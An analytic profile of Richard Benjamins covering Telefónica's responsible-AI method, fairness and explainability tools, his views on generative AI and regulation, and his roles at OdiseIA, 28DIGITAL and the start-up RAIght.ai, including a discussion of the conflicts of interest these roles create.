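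Luca Ethics works on a finished model without retraining it, so a company can apply it to systems it already uses. The authors acknowledge that methods which correct the data or the training usually perform better. The tool also needs data on which group each applicant belongs to, and in finance there are legal limits on collecting and using that data. Deleting it from the model does not remove the bias, because the group can be inferred from other variables. The software also cannot decide whether equal opportunity is the right criterion for instalment plans, so a person has to make that judgement.

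### Explaining what a model does

The 2019 paper connects this work to Benjamins's first field. The medical expert system MYCIN could trace its rules backwards to show a doctor why it had used a fact, how it had reached a conclusion, and why it had not reached a different one. A neural network has no such rules to trace, so its developers need other methods to explain its results.

One way to explain a complicated model is to train a second, simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate its answers. People can read the tree and see which features matter most. Another method marks the parts of the input that influenced a particular answer. If a program labels a photo as a cat but the marked pixels show the sofa, nobody should trust the program, even if it has been accurate so far.

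The comparison with MYCIN is useful, but it slightly overstates how well the older program could explain its conclusions. MYCIN could show which rules it had applied, but the rules contained little justification, which was one of the complaints that led to Benjamins's early research. The imitation tree may not match the original model in every case, so it can give a clear explanation of something the model did not do.

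Telefónica had two products with built-in explanations. One recommended phones to customers and wrote a sentence about the features behind each choice. The other, Luca Comms, detected unusual patterns in a company's communications and showed what would need to be different for a case to count as normal. Benjamins and his co-authors were also interested in research that combines the features a model detects with a knowledge-based reasoning system, but they considered this work too early for commercial use.

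Benjamins was also the tenth of twelve authors on a large survey of the field, published in a journal in 2020. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez et al., 2019) reviewed about 400 contributions and proposed a definition that depends on the audience. An AI system is explainable, for a given audience, if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. A list of weighted variables may therefore explain a credit model to an engineer but not to a customer who was refused credit. The definition makes explainability harder to measure, since a company has to find out whether each audience has understood. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept this and count the lack of agreed measures among the field's open problems.

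### What companies can act on, and what he leaves to governments

In the 2020 paper, Benjamins offers companies a way to choose from the many existing AI principles. He advises them first to separate the problems they can act on, such as fairness, transparency and privacy, from those for governments, such as the future of work, legal liability, autonomous weapons and the concentration of wealth. The 2019 paper also places malicious use and warfare outside a private company's reach. Benjamins then advises companies to write their principles for unintended effects, such as bias that nobody chose, because they can already control an explicit decision to use AI for a bad purpose. He returned to these choices in *A choices framework for the responsible use of AI* (2021), arguing that organisations make better decisions if they approach them methodically.

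The division is sensible for liability. A company cannot decide for itself who pays when an AI system injures someone, because courts and customers need one rule for everybody. The division works less well for jobs. Governments control unemployment benefits and public training, but Telefónica, which had 127,000 employees in 2019, decides whether a chatbot replaces its call-centre staff or helps them, and whether to retrain the people affected. The company could have adopted a principle to guide those decisions.

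Malicious use is a similar case. Only governments can punish it, but a company chooses its customers and can refuse to sell an analysis of people's movements to a buyer who might abuse it. Such decisions are deliberate, which is a reason to have a principle about them, since a written commitment is most useful when breaking it would be profitable. Telefónica's own text is less strict here than Benjamins's scheme, because in it the company takes some responsibility for fake news and addiction.

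The principles also leave out safety and robustness, meaning a system's ability to keep working under unusual or hostile conditions. Benjamins and his co-authors explain that safety matters to a telecoms company, in its antennas for instance, but is not specific to AI. In the 2020 paper he adds that the right choice depends on the sector, so an airline would give safety high priority.

This argument is weaker than it looks. The same 2019 paper describes how changes to a stop sign, imperceptible to a person, made a vision system read it as a 45 mph speed limit. That is a robustness failure peculiar to machine learning, and a fraud detector or a network controller could have similar ones. The paper treats it under security, which covers attacks but not a model that fails because the world has changed since its training. Privacy also has its own principle, although it is not specific to AI either.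 Telefónica no longer leaves robustness out. *We have updated our artificial intelligence principles* promises robust systems under the heading of privacy and security, and the company's current governance model requires an assessment of health and safety risks before a system goes into use.

### The MIT Sloan votes and generative AI

The MIT Sloan panel asked its members to vote on statements about responsible-AI programmes. Benjamins's page there lists seven votes.

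| Statement | His vote |
|---|---|
| Responsible AI should be on top management's agenda | Agree |
| Organisations should tie it to corporate social responsibility | Strongly agree |
| It constrains AI-related innovation | Disagree |
| Mature programmes minimise AI system failures | Agree |
| Executives usually think of it as a technology issue | Neither agree nor disagree |
| Programmes effectively address the risks of third-party tools | Strongly agree |
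| Most programmes are unprepared for the risks of generative AI | Disagree |

Some of his comments are more cautious than the votes. He explains why programmes should cover third-party tools, but this is not evidence that they do so effectively. He also warns that even a mature programme may not act on a "failure" that is good for business. He links the work to social responsibility because that department already has a team, a budget and objectives.

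The vote on generative AI is the most debatable. Benjamins argues that a good programme judges a system in a particular use. The same language model might power a medical chatbot, answer questions about public services, or fill in forms, and a company would assess it separately for each use. Assessing the model on its own would be either too strict or too lax, because the harm depends on the use. An invented fact is a nuisance in a draft advertisement but could kill someone in advice about a medicine dose.

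He is right that a company cannot skip this step, but there are good reasons to assess the general-purpose model too. The company that builds the chatbot usually cannot see what data went into the model or how its developer trained it. If the model has a flaw, each company that uses it may have to discover the flaw separately, and many will lack the skill. Some dangers, such as a model's ability to help a stranger write malicious software, are also unrelated to a company's intended use.

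The EU AI Act regulates certain high-risk uses and requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models and inform the businesses that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for risks that could spread widely and reduce those risks.

Benjamins's other views support this double approach better than his vote does. He compared third-party AI to the emissions of a company's suppliers, which are often larger than its own. Mobile Europe's *Telco to techco* reports that, after leaving Telefónica, he advised telecoms companies against building their own large language models because they cannot keep up with specialist firms. If he is right, these companies will depend on models whose development they cannot inspect, and a contractual right to verify a supplier's claims will be hard to use against a much larger technology firm.

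Telefónica's tools would also need changes. Luca Ethics compares rates of correct "yes" decisions, but a chatbot answers in free text, so its true positives are not simple to count.

In the Mobile Europe conversation, he also called the conflict between regulation and innovation overhyped. He said employees experiment more freely if they know somebody will catch a serious mistake. He expected companies' self-regulation to become more important in the next few years, while political resistance held back new laws, and thought regulation would catch up later.

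### The evidence on results

Benjamins and his co-authors call the combination of the method's parts successful, but the 2019 paper reports no measured outcomes, such as how many models turned out to be biased or how many products teams changed or cancelled after the questionnaire. Their statement that the company had "only started the journey" is a fairer description.

Research on other companies fills part of this gap. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. It found that awareness had grown and that companies had created formal roles and routines for this work, both of which were aims of the Telefónica method. However, more than 120 of the studies found that practitioners lacked the necessary expertise or training, and a similar number found that companies gave the work lower priority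 than building and launching products.

Some of the findings are directly relevant to a method that relies on self-assessment. Many practitioners who wanted to use fairness tools did not understand the difference between measures such as equal opportunity and equal acceptance rates. Some ran every measure in a toolkit and picked the ones that made their model look fair. An hour's course is unlikely to prevent this, although a Champion with expertise might. Deng and colleagues also warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company fills in forms and sets up committees but builds the same products as before.

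On the other hand, they recommend several measures that Telefónica's written method already included in 2020, such as checks early in development, named responsibilities and a clear route for raising concerns. It is much less certain whether such programmes reduce harm. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two included controlled experiments. Few looked at generative AI, so there is little evidence yet for Benjamins's claim that existing programmes are ready for it. Telefónica could test part of this itself, since its log should show how often a questionnaire raised a concern, and product records would show what the team did next.

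## OdiseIA and the advisory posts

Benjamins helped found OdiseIA, the Observatory of the Social and Ethical Impact of Artificial Intelligence, while he was still at Telefónica. It opened on 17 September 2019 at the Google Campus in Madrid. Two senior officials attended, one responsible for science policy and the other for digital affairs. Fundación Pablo VI's *Nace OdiseIA, el primer observatorio del impacto social y ético* describes OdiseIA as the first observatory of its kind in Spain and an independent non-profit association of companies, universities, institutions and individuals.

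### Founders, government and money

Idoia Salazar, a journalist who teaches at CEU San Pablo University in Madrid, is OdiseIA's president and the co-founder most closely linked to Benjamins. The first board also included Asunción Gómez-Pérez, who had been writing papers with Benjamins since 1998; Mar Cabra, an investigative journalist; Ángel Gómez de Ágreda, a colonel and cybersecurity specialist; and Mónica Villas, an engineer who had worked at IBM. Jesús Avezuela represented Fundación Pablo VI, the Catholic foundation he led as director general.

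Under Spanish law, the members' general assembly is an association's highest body, and a board manages its affairs between meetings. OdiseIA sought some of its early funding through the crowdfunding site Goteo. According to Punt TIC's *Project ethical and responsible use AI*, the donations would allow OdiseIA to become an independent association, though the launch announcement already called it one. OdiseIA has worked with Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. An observatory of AI's effects has to be able to criticise large AI companies, so it matters how much of its budget comes from them.

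Benjamins was first OdiseIA's vice president and became its chief executive around the time he left Telefónica. CDP listed him as vice president in a biography from his years as strategist, and CPDP, a European conference on privacy and data protection, did the same in one from his time as Chief Responsible AI Officer. EIT Digital called him chief executive after his departure in March 2024, as did MWC Barcelona in 2025.

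Two other biographies leave the order of his posts unclear. Telefónica's profile describes him as a former officer of the company but still lists him as OdiseIA's vice president, probably because somebody updated only his Telefónica title. The World Economic Forum's biography has "Vice President" in its heading and "CEO" in the text below. The latest dated record, from the DES technology conference in Málaga in June 2026, lists him as chief executive.

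### What OdiseIA does

OdiseIA set out to give advice and educate the public. In *Una ética para los robots*, Salazar considered education fundamental because people needed to know enough to drop their prejudices about AI and judge its real advantages and drawbacks. The observatory presented its plans for 2020 at CEU San Pablo. Fundación Pablo VI covered the event in *OdiseIA 2020*, under a headline declaring that the state cannot give up regulating technology.

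OdiseIA later signed an agreement with Universidad CEU San Pablo for joint research and training. According to Fundación Pablo VI's *OdiseIA y la Universidad CEU San Pablo se unen para desarrollar proyectos*, Salazar and Avezuela would oversee it with two of the university's deans. Salazar also teaches at the university.

She has also worked on three Spanish public policy projects, according to Tech Show Madrid's *Idoia Salazar*: the government's regulatory sandbox, a national seal for AI, and AESIA, the agency that supervises AI. In a regulatory sandbox, companies try out a law's requirements on real systems with guidance from the authorities, who learn which requirements are unclear or hard to meet. Work on these projects gives OdiseIA's president more direct influence than public education does.

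### cAIre and the hackathon

One of OdiseIA's main projects is cAIre, which concerns AI's effects on vulnerable groups, including at work. Its full name begins "Caring for vulnerable groups through AI Governance and fair AI". Benjamins presented it at UNESCO's forum on the ethics of AI in Bangkok in June 2025.

Part of the work is legal. Economist & Jurist's *El impacto de la inteligencia artificial en grupos vulnerables*, an analysis of court decisions from around the world, is linked to the project. A 2020 ruling from Bologna, not necessarily one of the project's cases, illustrates how such decisions can reveal harm that a check for software errors would miss. The court found that the food-delivery company Deliveroo had discriminated against some riders, because its ranking treated those who missed a shift through illness or a strike like those who simply did not turn up. The rule was the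 same for everyone, and the court identified the harm by asking why riders had been absent.

Court decisions are good evidence of harm because both sides could dispute the facts, but they are a poor guide to how common harm is. To bring a case, a person has to know that an algorithm was involved, suspect that it was unfair, and have the money or union support to go to court. People in vulnerable groups are less likely to manage all of this, so a study of rulings will tend to miss those with the least help.

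OdiseIA also held an international hackathon on AI for vulnerable groups, with Google.org and Fundación Pablo VI. Teams of people from different backgrounds each chose a problem that one of these groups faces in daily life and spent about a month on an AI solution. They finished it in person over three days, and the most innovative ideas won prizes, according to Fundación Pablo VI's *Hackathon, un encuentro con el talento y la inteligencia artificial*.

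### The framework with Salazar

In January 2020 Benjamins and Salazar published the preprint *Towards a framework for understanding societal and ethical implications of Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed the literature for problems that widespread use of AI might cause and sorted them into seven groups. They argued that a problem's origin determines whether it needs a technical, ethical, social or political solution, and who should provide it.

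The examples and the last column below are illustrations, not the paper's own.

| Group | Example | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Undesired effects | A hiring program prefers men because past managers did | The company that builds or uses it |
| Liability | A self-driving car injures a cyclist | Legislators and courts |
| Unknown consequences | Children grow up with AI tutors, and nobody knows how this affects their writing | Researchers, over many years |
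| Relations between people and robots | A widower prefers his care robot to visitors | Families and care services |
| Concentration of power and wealth | A few firms own most of the computing power | Competition and tax authorities |
| Intentional bad uses | A fraudster imitates a daughter's voice on the phone | Police, and the firm that sells the voice software |
| Weapons and warfare | A drone selects its own targets | Governments, through treaties |

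The framework is useful because people often group these problems together as "AI ethics", although they need different responses, such as company bias tests for hiring programs and treaties for autonomous weapons. It also explains why Benjamins advised companies that same year to leave some of the problems to governments.

However, the groups overlap because they are defined by different criteria. Undesired effects and bad uses differ by intention, weapons and robots are subjects, and "unknown consequences" depends on what people have found out so far. If a chatbot makes lonely teenagers lonelier, that is an undesired effect, it concerns relations between people and machines, and it is an unknown consequence until somebody studies it. If the group is meant to show who should act, the case could go to the company, parents or researchers. In practice all three would have something to do, and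 the framework does not specify who should act first.

Benjamins and Salazar also wrote books in Spanish for the general public. Global CIO Forum's *Dr. Idoia Salazar* translates the titles as *The Myth of the Algorithm: Tales and truths of Artificial Intelligence* and *The Algorithm and I: Guide to coexistence between human and artificial beings*. It names Benjamins as co-author of only the first, but his own biographies include both. Judging by its subtitle, *The Myth of the Algorithm* separates facts about AI from popular stories, much like the educational work Salazar planned for OdiseIA.

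### EIT Digital's supervisory board

Benjamins's outside post with the most formal power is chair of EIT Digital's supervisory board. EIT Digital, now called 28DIGITAL, is a non-profit association in Brussels that trains digital specialists and supports start-ups.

The board appoints the chief executive and the management committee, supervises their work, and approves the strategic decisions that the committee proposes, but it does not run the organisation from day to day. According to EIT Digital's 2023 call for members, the board meets four times a year and consists of partners' representatives and five independent members, and members can be paid for taking part in meetings. As a board member, Benjamins therefore has a say in who leads the organisation and in its strategy.

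He succeeded Linnar Viik, who had served for six years. Under the 2023 rules, a term lasts two years and the general assembly can renew it twice, for a maximum of six years. A term that began in 2024 would have ended in 2026. The DES conference still listed Benjamins as chairman in June 2026, so either his first term had not yet ended or he had begun a second.

### UNESCO, CDP Europe and Flowminder

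UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, which does not bind companies. UNESCO's business council is a voluntary group, formed around companies active in Latin America, whose members exchange experience and help to put the recommendation into practice. It cannot penalise its members. Benjamins co-founded the council and co-chaired it while he worked for Telefónica. By 2025 MWC Barcelona was calling him the council's former co-chair. Telefónica shared the chair with Microsoft, so he probably gave up the position when he left Telefónica. He has since joined UNESCO's AI Experts Without Borders, a network of specialists who help governments to apply the recommendation.

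He joined the board of CDP Europe before he left Telefónica and was still on it in June 2026. CDP asks companies to report their greenhouse-gas emissions, water use and effect on forests, and shares the answers with investors and large customers. A poor score or a refusal to answer can cost a company money or contracts, though CDP can't force it to cut its emissions. Benjamins's comparison between third-party AI and suppliers' emissions fits this work, since CDP also asks companies about their supply-chain emissions.

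Flowminder is closer to his technical experience. It is a non-profit that uses phone records and other data to estimate where people are and how they move, mainly for aid agencies and governments in poorer countries. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, the researchers who founded it used phone data to estimate where people had fled. Benjamins's Big Data for Social Good area at Telefónica made the same kind of estimate, but Flowminder has no network and needs operators to share their data. Having worked for an operator, Benjamins knows what makes one agree or refuse. His seat on the board appears only in biographies from after he left Telefónica, so he probably joined in 2024 or later.

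The World Economic Forum also lists him as an adviser to the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture, the European Parliament's AI Observatory and the Forum's own expert group on AI governance and regulation. It lists him as a former member of expert groups at the OECD and the mobile operators' association GSMA. These posts are advisory and carry no vote on any law or policy. His biographies mention no report or decision that he influenced through these posts.

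### RAIght.ai

After leaving Telefónica, Benjamins also went into business with RAIght.ai, a Spanish start-up that sells software for governing AI. MWC Barcelona's 2025 page lists him as "CEO and Founder" in the heading but "Co-CEO" in the text, so he seems to have shared the leadership then. In June 2026 the DES conference listed him as RAIght.ai's CEO.

IRCAI, a research centre in Ljubljana under UNESCO's auspices, describes the product in its catalogue of AI projects (*RAIGHT AI*, 2025). The software helps organisations identify, assess and reduce the risks of their AI systems, and comply with the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It combines machine learning, language processing and generative AI with guided steps and automatic comparisons against such frameworks. The intended customers include hospitals, banks and public authorities.

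Suppose a hospital wants a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The EU AI Act treats this as a high-risk use, so the hospital needs to know what documents to ask the supplier for, who will supervise the program, and what staff should do when they disagree with it. At Telefónica, a product manager would have started with the questionnaire and taken any doubts to a Champion. A smaller organisation has no Champion, so software that leads its staff through the same questions could be valuable. But the software may miss a risk, and a hospital without specialists is unlikely to notice.

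IRCAI rated the project "Promising" and listed its needs as funding, customers and public exposure, so it was still at an early stage in 2025. The entry includes no test results to support its claim that the platform "ensures" transparency and compliance.

### Selling what the observatory recommends

Benjamins leads both a non-profit that promotes responsible AI and a company that sells tools for it. This is a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, because his private interest could affect his public role, but it does not imply misconduct. If OdiseIA warns companies that they are unprepared for the AI Act, some may look for software like RAIght.ai's. OdiseIA's members are also potential customers. RAIght.ai would also benefit if a national seal or the supervisory agency favoured the kind of documentation its platform produces, and OdiseIA's president has worked on both.

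His position at 28DIGITAL adds another possible conflict of interest. The organisation helps start-ups grow, and he chaired its supervisory board while RAIght.ai, the company he founded, was looking for funding. There is no sign that 28DIGITAL has supported RAIght.ai, or that OdiseIA has steered anyone towards it.

In his defence, Benjamins is open about the overlap, and his conference biographies name both organisations. Few people have built a responsible-AI programme in a multinational, and a rule that barred them all from going into business would leave companies with less experienced advisers. RAIght.ai also bases its work on public documents, including the OECD's principles and the UNESCO recommendation, which customers can read for themselves.

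But disclosure only helps people who know about both roles and can judge the advice. The biographies that name the two organisations mention no safeguard, such as a rule that Benjamins leaves the room when OdiseIA discusses compliance software. 28DIGITAL's rules bar an independent board member from acting for a member organisation or holding a direct or indirect interest in one. OdiseIA could apply a similar rule to its partners, and publish its donors' names and any dealings with RAIght.ai.

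In 2021 Benjamins and 16 co-authors, led by Christoph Ebell, published *Towards intellectual freedom in an AI Ethics Global Community*, which examines how corporate interests can clash with research on AI ethics. They wrote it after Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team, lost their jobs.

### Regulation and advanced AI

Since leaving Telefónica, Benjamins has spoken more about companies' governance than about new laws. He told Mobile Europe that self-regulation would become more important. That would favour RAIght.ai, which sells governance software, but the company also uses the AI Act, so it can gain from binding rules too.

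He has said very little in public about the risks of advanced AI, such as systems that escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. None of the titles dblp listed for him up to October 2025 is about these risks. His only paper there from after his departure, a 2024 preprint with four co-authors, presents a resource for testing whether programs can distinguish the meanings of a Spanish word. In the 2020 framework, a biological weapon would come under bad uses or warfare, but loss of control has no group of its own and would have to go under unknown consequences.

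RAIght.ai's product description cites the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of risks that includes dangerous capabilities and AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. The citation shows that the company knows of the catalogue, but not how seriously Benjamins takes these risks or what he thinks governments should do about them.
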